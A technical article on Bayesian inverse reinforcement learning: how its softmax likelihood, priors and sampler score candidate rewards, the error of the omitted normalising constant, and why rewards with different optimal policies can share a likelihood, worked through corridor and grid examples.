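# The likelihood in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and the rewards it cannot tell apart

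## Inferring a reward function from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The observer assumes that the agent was trying to maximise some numerical reward and looks for one that would explain what it did. Russell posed the problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave early methods for solving it. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) then proposed a version, usually called BIRL, that gives every candidate reward a probability instead of selecting one. These probabilities depend on a likelihood, a formula that scores each candidate by how good the observed actions would be for an agent with that reward. Two candidates can score the same but imply opposite behaviour in a situation the observer never saw, which matters to anyone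 who plans to act on the result.

### Rewards, policies and Q*

Most of this work describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule for the probability of each next state after the agent takes an action in a state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A reward function R assigns each state, or each step between states, a number for how good it is for the agent. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward that arrives after t further steps by γ^t. The agent's return is the sum of the discounted rewards.

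For example, suppose five states lie in a row, numbered 1 to 5. The agent chooses to move one state left or right, and the move always succeeds. States 1 (orange) and 5 (black) are terminal, so the episode ends when the agent enters either one. Entering state 1 gives a reward of o, entering state 5 gives k, and every other move gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward is multiplied by 1 if the agent earns it on its first move, 0.9 on its second, and 0.81 on its third. If o is 1, an agent in state 2 can get a return of 1 by moving left, while an agent that walks from state 4 to state 1 gets 0.81.

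A policy is a rule that gives an action in every state, and it is optimal if no other rule earns a higher expected return. The standard tool for finding one is Q*(s,a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies an equation that refers back to itself:

Q*(s,a) = expected value of [ reward for the step + γ × (highest Q* available in the next state) ]

A policy is optimal exactly when it picks, in every state, an action with the highest Q*. Actions can tie for the highest Q*, so a single reward can have several optimal policies. In the corridor, Q* for "left" in state 2 is o, since the move ends the episode. For "right" it is 0.9 times the best return available from state 3.

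### The reverse problem

Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a good policy given a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from a demonstration D, a list of observed state-action pairs, with the rest of the Markov decision process known. Russell's original definition, as Ramachandran and Amir give it, includes measurements of the agent's behaviour "in a variety of circumstances", but in practice that variety is often missing.

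Inferring the reward is useful when the learner will face situations outside the demonstration. Otherwise, copying the actions may well be enough, but demonstrations rarely cover everything. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging into a congested freeway. Recordings of real traffic exist, but none shows what a driver would do in every contingency. Arora and Doshi also point out that a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in how actions turn out, can make a copied policy useless while the reward behind it stays valid, so a learner that has the reward can compute a new policy. In one well-known application, researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight, then used the inferred reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres.

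Sometimes the reward is of interest in itself, as in models of animal behaviour or of a poker opponent. But a learner that has to act infers a reward mainly so that it can choose actions in states where nobody has shown it what to do. An error in the inferred reward therefore matters even if it only shows up in those states.

### Why the answer is never unique

Ng and Russell characterised the whole set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal, and found it large. The argument is short. Fix the observed policy π. Its return from each state is a linear function of the reward, because it is a discounted sum of rewards along paths whose probabilities are already known. For π to be optimal, no single deviation may pay: in each state, taking some other action once and then going back to π must not raise the return. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse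 Reinforcement Learning*, write the condition for rewards on states as

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0, for every action a

where P_π and P_a are the tables of transition probabilities under the policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product of the inverse matrix with R gives the policy's return from each state, and the bracket in front compares where the policy leads next with where the alternative leads.

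These inequalities all have zero on the right-hand side, so if R satisfies them, 2R and the all-zero reward do too. Every policy is optimal under the all-zero reward, so it is consistent with any behaviour. This also causes trouble in practice, because a solver that imposes only the optimality constraints may return a constant reward, depending on how it breaks ties (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, 2026). Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives. This excludes the trivial rewards, but it only chooses among rewards that already fit the demonstrations and adds no evidence about which is correct.

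Even after constant rewards are excluded, more than one reward function can explain the demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir give a small decision process in which the expert keeps returning to one state, where its action can lead back to that state or to either of two others. A high reward at any of the three would explain the behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) attributes the ambiguity to Q, which is the sum of the immediate reward and the value of what comes later. A policy gives information about this sum but not about how it divides between the two, so an observer can assume almost any future values and then find immediate rewards that fit the policy. That analysis concerns agents whose choices are partly random, so randomness alone does not remove the ambiguity. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*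 (2025) also treats the problem as ill-posed under BIRL's model of behaviour.

The Bayesian response is to stop asking for one reward. The learner begins with a prior P(R), its probabilities for the candidate rewards before it sees any behaviour. The likelihood P(D|R) is the probability that an agent with reward R would have produced the demonstration; BIRL makes an action more probable the higher its Q*, through a softmax formula. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the learner's probabilities after the demonstration:

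P(R|D) = P(D|R) × P(R) / P(D)

The denominator is the same for every R, so it does not affect comparisons between rewards. The prior can be uniform within some bounds, or it can favour rewards close to zero if most states probably do not matter much. Ramachandran and Amir show that, when the expert is optimal and the learner sees its full policy, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under one such prior, so what had looked like a rule of thumb in the algorithm corresponds to a prior belief. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, describe a posterior as capturing the full state of knowledge, subject to the chosen representation. That qualification matters because a posterior can distinguish between two rewards only if the prior or the likelihood does.

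### Rewards that share an optimal policy

Much of this non-uniqueness is harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, compare what the data determine about the reward with what the user needs to know. The ambiguity does not matter if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. For example, a user who wants an optimal policy needs only a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one.

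In the corridor, take the rewards (o,k) = (1,0) and (1,0.5). Under both, the agent should go left from every state. Even from state 4, the orange end is worth 0.81, which is more than the 0.5 available one step to the right. A learner that mistakes one reward function for the other therefore still acts optimally. Doubling both rewards doesn't change the best actions either, since it only changes the units. Potential shaping also leaves them unchanged, though this is less obvious. It gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Suppose Φ is 1 for state 3 and 0 for all the others. Entering state 3 then adds 0.9 to the reward and leaving it subtracts 1, but the subtraction comes one step later and is discounted to 0.9, so the two cancel. An agent that starts in state 3 loses 1 whichever way it goes.

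*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a condition spelled out by Skalse and colleagues to state exactly when two rewards have the same optimal actions in every state. Given one reward, we can construct others by choosing any new value for each state, then setting the rewards so that each originally optimal action attains exactly its state's value and every other action attains less. The rewards constructed this way are exactly those that share the original optimal policies.

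Amin and Singh prove that adding the same constant to the reward of every state never changes optimal behaviour in processes that run forever. In a task that ends, like the corridor, it can change the optimal policy, because a bonus for every step gives the agent a reason to delay the ending.

All of this holds only while the environment stays the same. If the orange end is walled off, the reward (1,0.5) sends the agent to the black end, while (1,0) leaves it indifferent. In a grid example from Amin and Singh, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. This behavior fits a reward at x alone, but it equally fits a reward at x plus a smaller one at another square y, which the agent passes when y lies on a shortest path. Moving the walls distinguishes these two rewards. Amin and Singh also tried to recover rewards in 10-by-10 mazes where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1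 and the rest nothing. Even with the full policy from a single maze, their best estimate was off by more than 5 at its worst square. If the experimenter can design the environments without restriction, however, the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards may depend on the next state and the dynamics change in enough places, many kinds of data leave the learned reward essentially unconstrained in the new environment.

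### Rewards that agree only where the demonstrator went

A different ambiguity arises even when the environment stays the same. The learner usually sees a demonstration that covers only some of the states, not a full policy. Every demonstrated action can then be optimal under two rewards whose optimal actions differ in the other states.

Amin and Singh treat a trajectory as a partial policy and count a reward as consistent with it if some optimal policy for that reward matches the trajectory on the states it visits. *Generalizing Behavior* similarly defines a set of rewards that make a policy optimal on a chosen subset of states. This set is larger than the policy's behavioural equivalence class, which is the set of rewards under which the whole policy is optimal. Skalse and colleagues show that in states an optimal demonstrator never visits, the reward can take almost any value, as long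 as it doesn't make leaving the demonstrated path better than following it.

Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure the damage by policy loss, which is the return lost, under the true reward, by following the learned policy instead of the optimal one. In a deterministic task, a learner that starts where the demonstrator started can retrace the same path and lose nothing. If it starts elsewhere or strays from that path, it must rely on the part of the reward that the demonstration did not determine. Arora and Doshi note that two mostly similar rewards can produce considerably different behaviour, and that a wrong action in just one state may be enough to spoil the task. Ambiguity that changes the learner's behaviour can do real harm, and a likelihood that uses only the demonstrated actions is poorly suited to removing it.

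### Four rewards and one observed step

In the corridor, the demonstration is a single observation that the agent went left in state 2. Four candidate reward functions might explain this choice. All four assign a reward of 1 to the orange end, and they differ only in the reward they assign to the black end.

| Candidate | (o, k) | Q*(2, left) | Q*(2, right) | Optimal in state 3 | Optimal in state 4 | Fits "left" in state 2? |
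|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.81 | either | right | yes |
| B | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.81 | left | left | yes |
| C | (1, 1.1) | 1 | 0.891 | right | right | yes |
| D | (1, 2) | 1 | 1.62 | right | right | no |

The values for "right" in state 2 assume that the agent acts optimally after that step. Under A, it can continue to the black end or turn back to the orange one, and either way it collects 1 on its third move, which is discounted to 0.81. Under B, the black end gives no reward, so the agent turns back, again for 0.81. Under C, it continues to the black end and collects 1.1 × 0.81 = 0.891, still less than the 1 it would get by going left immediately. Under D, continuing to the black end yields 2 × 0.81 = 1.62, so an optimal agent would not have gone left.

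In state 3, the values of "left" and "right" are 0.9 and 0.9 under A, 0.9 and 0.729 under B, 0.9 and 0.99 under C, and 1.458 and 1.8 under D. In state 4, they are 0.81 and 1 under A, 0.81 and 0 under B, 0.891 and 1.1 under C, and 1.62 and 2 under D.

So if the agent made no mistake, the single step rules out D and leaves A, B and C. But B and C prescribe opposite actions in states 3 and 4, where C and D prescribe the same ones. A learner that confuses B with C still acts optimally from state 2, but not from state 4. If the truth is B and the learner settles on C, it steps from state 4 into the black end and gets 0, when going left would have brought 0.81. If the truth is C and the learner settles on B, it goes left and gets 0.81 instead of 1.1.

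## How Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning scores a reward

To compare A, B, C and D, a learner needs a number for how well each one explains the step to the left. Ramachandran and Amir get that number from a model of the demonstrator, whom they call the expert. Most later work on BIRL keeps their model but corrects one part of it.

### The model of the expert

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning makes two assumptions about the expert. First, the expert is trying to maximise its total reward, so it doesn't take random actions to explore. Second, it follows a stationary policy, so what it does in a state doesn't depend on the time or on earlier events. An agent that has already learned its task by reinforcement learning would meet both assumptions.

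From stationarity they conclude that the observations are independent. The probability of the demonstration is then a product with one factor for each observed pair:

P(D|R) = P((s₁,a₁)|R) × P((s₂,a₂)|R) × … × P((s_k,a_k)|R)

The state-action pairs along a trajectory are not literally independent, because the state at the second step depends on the action at the first. Stationarity guarantees a weaker property that is enough for the method: given the current state, the action does not depend on the earlier steps. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) assumes only that the actions are independent given the Q-values.

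The next step is to fill in each factor. To make actions with a higher Q* more probable, Ramachandran and Amir use an exponential:

P((s,a)|R) = exp(α Q*(s,a)) / Z

Z is a normalising constant that turns the scores into probabilities. "Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" doesn't derive the exponential from anything deeper, and says only that it satisfies the paper's assumptions and is easy to reason with. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the score of a whole demonstration depends on the sum of the Q* values of its actions. The likelihood has the same form as the Boltzmann distribution in physics, so many papers call an expert modelled this way "Boltzmann rational".

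The model is slightly inconsistent, since Q* is calculated as if the expert acts optimally from the next step on, while the exponential gives mistakes some probability at every step. For an expert that rarely errs, the inconsistency is small.

The parameter α expresses the learner's confidence that the expert picks good actions. At α = 0, every action is equally probable and the demonstration carries no information. As α grows, the best action takes up nearly all the probability. Ramachandran and Amir note that α is strictly another unknown, but they treat it as fixed for simplicity. Only the product of α and Q* enters the formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling α, and the value of α means little without the scale of the rewards. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as a weighted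 sum of features and require the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1. They fix the scale this way because policy loss would otherwise grow or shrink with it.

BIRL can also use other models of the expert. Bajgar and colleagues list some alternatives, including one in which the probability of a whole trajectory rises exponentially with its return, and one in which the expert is rational apart from occasional lapses. Each gives a different likelihood, but Bayes' rule applies in the same way. The exponential in Q* remains the usual choice, and Brown and Niekum cite several studies in which it predicted human actions well.

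### Priors over rewards

The posterior also depends on the prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggest that a learner with no other information should treat the rewards of different states as independent draws from one distribution. They propose several distributions for different kinds of problem, and one prior that does not assume independence.

| Prior | Probability of R(s) = r, up to a constant | Suits |
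|---|---|---|
| Uniform | the same for all r from −R_max to R_max | no idea about the rewards |
| Gaussian | exp(−r² / 2σ²) | most states matter little |
| Laplacian | exp(−abs(r) / 2σ) | most states matter little, a few may matter a lot |
| Beta | 1 / √[(r/R_max)(1 − r/R_max)] | planning problems with a few goal states |
| Ising | exp(−J Σ R(s)R(s′) − H Σ R(s)), for all states jointly | neighbouring states with related rewards |

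The Beta prior puts most of its weight near the two ends of the range, so a state is probably either worthless or very valuable. The Ising prior comes from the physics of magnets. Its first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring states, and under the paper's sign convention, a negative J makes neighbours tend to have similar rewards.

They tested the Ising prior on adventure games, in which an agent looks for treasure in a dungeon and avoids guards and traps. A state is a list of facts, such as whether the agent has the key and whether the door is locked. States that differ in one fact often have similar rewards. For example, once the agent has picked up the treasure, it no longer matters whether the door is locked. With this prior, the inferred rewards were significantly closer to the true ones than with a uniform or Gaussian prior. Background knowledge can therefore make the inferred rewards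 more accurate, but the designer has to have that knowledge and build it into the prior by hand.

### Sampling the posterior

With a likelihood and a prior, the posterior in their paper is

P(R|D) = (1/Z′) × exp(α Σ Q*(sᵢ,aᵢ)) × P(R)

This distribution is usually impossible to calculate in full because there are too many possible rewards. Ramachandran and Amir instead draw samples from it with a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, a random walk through the space of rewards that visits each region in proportion to its probability. Each step compares the current reward with a proposed one using only the ratio of their probabilities, so there is no need to calculate the normalizing constant.

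The expensive part is computing Q* for every proposed reward, because this means solving the decision process again. Their sampler, PolicyWalk, reduces the cost by keeping track of the optimal policy as it goes:

1. Start from a random point on a grid of reward vectors and find its optimal policy.
2. Propose a neighbouring point on the grid.
3. Compute the Q-values of the current policy under the proposed reward. This is cheap, because for a fixed policy they are linear in the reward.
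4. If some action now beats the policy's own choice, the policy is no longer optimal, so update it, starting from the old one.
5. Move to the proposed reward if it is more probable than the current one. If it is less probable, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.

In the corridor, with a grid spacing of 0.1, moving from (1,0.3) to (1,0.4) keeps "left" optimal everywhere, so step 4 leaves the policy unchanged. Moving from (1,0.8) to (1,0.9) changes the best action in state 4, where going left is worth 0.81, but not in states 2 and 3, so the old policy needs updating only in state 4.

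Suppose the prior is uniform and R_max is at most of order 1/N, where N is the number of states. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the walk then comes within an error ε of the posterior in a number of steps of order N² log(1/ε). They say the limit on R_max is not really a restriction, because the rewards can be multiplied by a constant afterwards without changing the optimal policy. Rescaling does preserve the policy, but at a fixed α, smaller rewards mean smaller differences in αQ*, so the theorem covers only learners that draw weak conclusions from each action.

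The average of the samples estimates the mean reward, and the optimal policy for this mean minimises the expected policy loss.

Later samplers mostly try to reduce the computation needed for planning. Bajgar and colleagues note that a method like PolicyWalk may have to solve the planning problem thousands of times. Their method proposes the Q-values first and then computes the reward with one subtraction for each state and action, taking Q*(s,a) minus the discounted expected value of the next state. Its successor, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026), replaces the random walk with a neural network that approximates the posterior, and can learn from the raw pixels of two Atari games. Both methods make BIRL usable on much larger problems, but they keep a likelihood based on the exponential of Q*, so their faster sampling doesn't help distinguish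 rewards that give the same likelihood.

### The original experiments

Ramachandran and Amir tested BIRL on random decision processes with 10 to 1000 states, drawing the true rewards from a Gaussian distribution. They simulated two imperfect experts, one that learned by trial and error and stopped a little short of the optimal policy, and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. They then ran BIRL, with a uniform prior, and Ng and Russell's algorithm on the experts' trajectories. BIRL's inferred rewards were substantially closer to the true rewards, and its policy loss was substantially lower.

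For small processes they also checked the posterior itself. They collected the generated rewards that had led the expert to the same trajectory and plotted them beside samples from the posterior for two states of a 16-state process. The two sets of points look very similar. The check is useful because it tests the distribution and not just the best guess, but it covers only two of the sixteen dimensions and the comparison is made by eye.

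The results support BIRL as an improvement on the earlier algorithm when the expert is imperfect, which is where a probabilistic model would be expected to help. They provide less evidence about how well the inferred reward works in other settings. Ramachandran and Amir leave open how well it would work for a learner whose environment behaves differently from the expert's.

### The normalising constant

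The derivation has a gap in how it handles the constant Z. For any fixed reward, Z must make the probabilities of the different actions the expert might have taken add up to 1, but Ramachandran and Amir never write it out. In their posterior, they combine it with P(D) into Z′, and they point out that the sampler doesn't need Z′ because it only uses ratios.

This is fine for P(D), which is the same for every reward. But Z is a sum of terms like exp(αQ*), which depend on the reward, so it doesn't cancel in the ratio of two rewards' posterior probabilities. The proof of their theorem on sampling speed has the same problem, because it takes the log posterior under a uniform prior to be α times the sum of the Q* values, with no term for Z.

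Without Z, the demonstration in the corridor can't distinguish the four candidates. The observed action is "left" in state 2, and its Q* is 1 under A, B, C and D, so all four score exp(α), even though an agent with reward D would have gone right. The reward at the black end doesn't affect the score, because Q* for "left" in state 2 is just o. A fifth candidate, (2,4), would score exp(2α) and beat the other four, although it is only D doubled and also contradicts the demonstration. A learner that used this formula would mostly conclude that the rewards are large.

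*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes the normalising constant in BIRL as a form of calibration. Because of it, a reward function gains nothing by raising the return of every trajectory. Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, show what happens when a robot leaves it out. Their model scores whole trajectories where BIRL scores single actions, but the logic is the same. A person shows a robot how to hold a cup, and the robot has to decide whether the person wants it horizontal or vertical. If the person holds it perfectly horizontal, the pose scores −5 under the "horizontal" reward, the best score that reward can give, and about −1.6 under the "vertical" reward, the worst that reward can give. Without the normaliser, the robot compares these scores directly and concludes that the person wants the cup vertical. Assuming a more reliable teacher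 only makes the robot more certain of the wrong answer.

Hoegerman and Losey also prove that one can ignore the normaliser when it is the same for every candidate reward. If rewards are weighted sums of features, with weight vectors of length 1, the normaliser is the same for all of them when the feature vectors of all possible trajectories form a sphere centred on zero. They consider this condition hard to ensure in practice, and the corridor certainly doesn't come close to meeting it.

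The correction is to divide by the sum over all the actions available in the same state:

P(a|s,R) = exp(α Q*(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(α Q*(s,b))

This is a softmax. Brown and Niekum write the likelihood this way and attribute it to Ramachandran and Amir, who may well have intended it and only lost track of Z in later steps. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, keep the denominators when they compare two rewards. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) call it the standard model. From here on, "standard BIRL" means this likelihood, with one softmax for each demonstrated state.

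Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(αQ*(s,a)) gives an equivalent form that is easier to interpret:

P(a|s,R) = 1 / Σ_b exp(−α [Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,b)])

The bracket is the action gap, the Q* of the demonstrated action minus the Q* of an alternative in the same state. Only these gaps matter. Adding 100 to the Q* of every action in a state changes nothing, a property that Bajgar and colleagues build into their 2026 method by modelling how the Q-values vary together. With α = 10, the corridor's four candidates now look like this:

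| Candidate | (o, k) | Score without the normaliser | Action gap in state 2 | Softmax likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | exp(10) | 0.19 | 0.870 |
| B | (1, 0) | exp(10) | 0.19 | 0.870 |
| C | (1, 1.1) | exp(10) | 0.109 | 0.748 |
| D | (1, 2) | exp(10) | −0.62 | 0.002 |

D is now about 400 times less likely than A or B. C is slightly less likely than A or B, by an amount that vanishes as α grows. The doubled candidate (2,4) has a gap of −1.24 and is even less likely than D.

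This correction takes almost no extra computation in a small problem, because PolicyWalk already computes the Q-values of all the actions and the denominator is a short sum over them. The sum becomes difficult when a robot has a continuous space of possible motions, which is the case Hoegerman and Losey address. The theorem on sampling speed also seems to hold after the correction. When the rewards are as small as the theorem requires, the logarithm of each softmax varies only slightly between rewards, so the same kind of bound should hold with a different constant.

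### What cancels from the probability of a trajectory

The softmax gives the probability of an action in a given state. It is not yet the probability of the whole demonstration, because the states also have to come from somewhere. For a trajectory with states s₁, …, s_k and actions a₁, …, a_k, the full probability is

P(D|R) = P(s₁) × Π P(a_t|s_t,R) × Π P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)

The first factor is the probability of starting in s₁. The first product contains a softmax term for each action, and the second contains the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. Only the softmax terms contain R. The starting probability depends on the task, and the probabilities of the moves depend on the environment.

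Call the factors without R c. Bayes' rule then gives

P(R|D) = c × Π P(a_t|s_t,R) × P(R) / [c × Σ_R′ Π P(a_t|s_t,R′) × P(R′)]

and c cancels. Both papers by Bajgar and colleagues and the one by Topper and colleagues make this simplification. In the corridor, suppose the agent starts in state 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. Each candidate's likelihood is then a third of the value in the table, and the posterior is the same as if the agent always started in state 2.

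The algebra is sound, but by writing P(s₁) without R, it assumes that the starting state is independent of the reward. If the demonstrator, or someone else who knew the reward, picked the starting state, the factor would be P(s₁|R) and would stay in the posterior. The formula also omits the decision about when to stop recording, which would add another such factor if it depended on R.

The demonstrator's own actions help determine the later states in a trajectory. If an agent starts in state 3 and goes right to state 4, the softmax for going right already counts the evidence from its arrival there. But BIRL also accepts disjoint state-action pairs, which Brown and Niekum count as an advantage. With such data, no earlier action explains why a particular state is in the set, and the likelihood treats every state as given. Standard BIRL therefore scores how good an action was in a given state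 without accounting for why that state was shown.

### Weak and strong sampling

Psychologists who study how people generalise from examples call this a sampling assumption. In *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, Navarro, Dry and Lee distinguish weak sampling, in which the choice of example does not depend on the hypothesis, from strong sampling, in which the true hypothesis generates the example.

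Suppose a visitor wants to know which buses stop outside a hotel. One hypothesis is that buses 1 to 10 do, and the other is that buses 1 to 50 do. In weak sampling, the visitor picks bus 7 from a timetable and finds that it stops there. This result was equally likely under both hypotheses, so it favours neither. If the visitor instead waits at the stop and bus 7 arrives first, the observation has probability 1/10 under the first hypothesis and 1/50 under the second, assuming that all the buses are equally frequent. This favours the narrower hypothesis by a factor of five. After three such buses, all numbered 10 or below, the factor is 125.

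If two hypotheses both fit an example, weak sampling does not change their relative probabilities. Under the simplest kind of strong sampling, each hypothesis divides its probability equally among the examples it allows, so the one that allows fewer examples becomes more probable relative to the other. The two cases differ only in how the learner believes the data were generated.

Assuming strong sampling lets a learner infer more from each example, but it can lead to conclusions that are too strong. Navarro and colleagues imagine someone learning how strong beer is from four Australian bottles, each about 4.5% alcohol. Treating them as independent draws from all the beers in the world would give strong evidence that every beer is between 4% and 5%, even though Belgian ales can be stronger. Their model therefore gives each observation some probability of being strongly sampled and treats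 it as weakly sampled otherwise. In two experiments, most people's generalisations fitted a mixture of the two, though individuals differed a lot in how much weight they gave to each.

Standard BIRL assumes that the reward generates the action through the softmax, which is why the action can count against D. It assumes that the state, however, is weakly sampled. This second assumption is exactly right in some settings, such as the active version of IRL that Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues test, where the learner picks the state from which the next demonstration starts. The learner doesn't know the true reward, so it can't learn anything new about the reward from its own choice of state.

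It is less clearly right when the demonstrator chooses the state. Suppose someone asks the agent in the corridor for an example of a state where going left is a best move, and the agent picks one of the qualifying states at random. Under A two states qualify, because left and right tie in state 3, so the probability of picking state 2 is 1/2. Under B three states qualify, so the probability is 1/3. Under C only state 2 qualifies, so the probability is 1, and under D no state does, so it is 0. The observation now favours C over B by three to one, whereas the softmax with α = 10 slightly favoured B. But if the agent had just happened to start in state 2, a learner that assumed this procedure would favour C for no good reason.

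## Rewards with different optimal policies and the same likelihood

At α = 10, the softmax gives B and C fairly similar likelihoods, although their optimal policies take opposite actions in states 3 and 4. If the demonstrator never makes mistakes, the two likelihoods become equal. Brown and Niekum claim more generally that BIRL gives the same score to rewards with different optimal policies, as long as each of those policies is consistent with the demonstration. To see why, we can separate the rewards that make a whole policy optimal from the rewards that make only the demonstrated actions optimal.

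### The rewards that make a policy optimal

The behavioural equivalence class BEC(π) is the set of rewards under which a policy π is optimal. Brown and Niekum describe it for rewards that are weighted sums of features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w gives each feature a weight. With finitely many states, any reward R(s) can be written this way, since every state can have its own feature. In the corridor, two features are enough, one for entering the orange end and one for entering the black end, so w is (o,k).

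Let μ_π(s,a) be the expected feature counts, meaning the discounted number of times the agent meets each feature if it takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. Then

Q^π(s,a) = w · μ_π(s,a)

The counts depend on the policy and the environment but not on w, so a learner can compute them once and reuse them for every candidate reward. The condition for π to be optimal, that no single deviation pays, then becomes

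w · (μ_π(s,π(s)) − μ_π(s,b)) ≥ 0, for every state s and every action b

If π is optimal, Q^π equals Q*, and the inequality holds because an optimal policy always picks an action with the highest Q*. Conversely, suppose the inequality holds everywhere. Then π attains the highest Q^π in every state, so Q^π satisfies the equation that defines Q*. That equation has only one solution when γ is below 1, so Q^π equals Q* and π is optimal.

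Each inequality restricts the weight vectors to a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary through zero. BEC(π) is the intersection of these half-spaces, so it is a cone. Any positive multiple of a reward in the set is also in the set, and so is the average of any two. Brown and Niekum credit the result to *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and the matrix condition in the first section is the same result with a separate reward for each state.

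B's optimal policy in the corridor is to go left everywhere. In state 4 the feature counts are (0.81, 0) for "left" and (0, 1) for "right", so the inequality is 0.81o − k ≥ 0. In state 2 they are (1, 0) for "left" and (0.81, 0) for "right", because an agent that steps right and then follows the policy goes back to the orange end. This gives 0.19o ≥ 0. State 3 adds no further constraint. BEC is therefore the set of rewards with o ≥ 0 and k ≤ 0.81o. It contains B but not A, C or D, which all make the black end valuable enough for an agent in state 4 to go right.

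### A six-state grid

Brown and Niekum use a grid with two rows of three cells to illustrate the difference between a policy and a demonstration. The top left cell is terminal. The top middle cell is grey, and the other five are white. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and a move off the grid leaves it where it is. The agent gets a reward of w0 in every white cell, including the terminal one, and w1 in the grey cell. The discount factor is 0.9.

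The policy in the example always heads for the terminal cell but avoids the grey one. From the top right corner it goes down, left, left and up, when two steps to the left would have been enough. After removing redundant inequalities, Brown and Niekum find that two remain:

w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ 2.539 w0

The limit on w0 comes from the agent's choice to finish. In the bottom left cell, the agent could bump into the wall once before moving up. The delay would add γ²w0 to its return, so waiting would be better if w0 were positive.

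The number 2.539 comes from the top right corner, where the two routes have these returns:

Around the grey cell: w0 + γw0 + γ²w0 + γ³w0 + γ⁴w0

Through the grey cell: w0 + γw1 + γ²w0

The terms w0 and γ²w0 appear in both and cancel. Dividing what is left by γ shows that the detour is at least as good when

(1 + γ² + γ³) w0 ≥ w1

and 1 + 0.9² + 0.9³ = 1 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 2.539. Since both weights are negative or zero, this means that a visit to the grey cell must cost at least 2.539 times as much as a visit to a white one. With weights (−1,−3), for example, the detour returns −4.10 and the direct route −4.51. With (−1,−2), the direct route returns −3.61 and the detour is a mistake.

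Now suppose the learner sees only one demonstration, along the bottom row. From the bottom middle cell the agent goes left and then up, when it could have gone up through the grey cell and then left. Both routes take two moves, so the choice only shows that grey is no better than white:

w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ w0

This set includes (−1,−2) and equal weights such as (−1,−1). Under both, an agent in the top right corner should cut through the grey cell. Brown and Niekum point out that a demonstration starting in that corner would have given the same inequalities as the full policy. Whether a single trajectory is enough in this grid therefore depends on where it starts.

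Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, propose measuring how much uncertainty a demonstration leaves. They draw weight vectors at random from a box and count the share that satisfies the inequalities. If both weights in the grid can range from −1 to 1, the bottom-row demonstration leaves 12.5% of the box and the full policy leaves 4.9%. So about 61% of the weights that explain the demonstration prescribe the wrong action in the top right corner. A box of a different shape would give a different percentage, but the wrong weights are clearly not rare.

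### The rewards that make a demonstration optimal

The set that matters for the likelihood is the consistent set C(D), which contains every reward under which all the demonstrated actions are optimal:

C(D) = { R : Q*(s,a) ≥ Q*(s,b) under R, for every (s,a) in D and every action b }

Q* is different for each reward, since it assumes that the agent continues in whatever way is best under that reward.

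In the corridor, "left" in state 2 is worth o. After a step to the right, the agent can turn back and collect 0.81o, or continue to the black end and collect 0.81k. If both ends have negative rewards, it can also walk back and forth forever and collect 0. For "left" to be optimal, o must be at least as large as all of these, so C(D) is the set where

o ≥ 0 and o ≥ 0.81k

A, B and C meet both conditions, and candidate D fails the second.

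Brown and Niekum use a slightly different set, which they write BEC(D|π). They take the feature-count inequalities for π and keep only those for the demonstrated actions. They compute the feature counts as if the agent follows the demonstrator's policy π after the first action, even when the candidate reward would make another continuation better. For example, if π is B's policy, an agent that steps right from state 2 then turns back, and the only inequality is 0.19o ≥ 0, which doesn't involve the black end. BEC(D|π) therefore contains candidate D, and it would also contain (1,100), although no agent with those rewards would turn back after stepping right.

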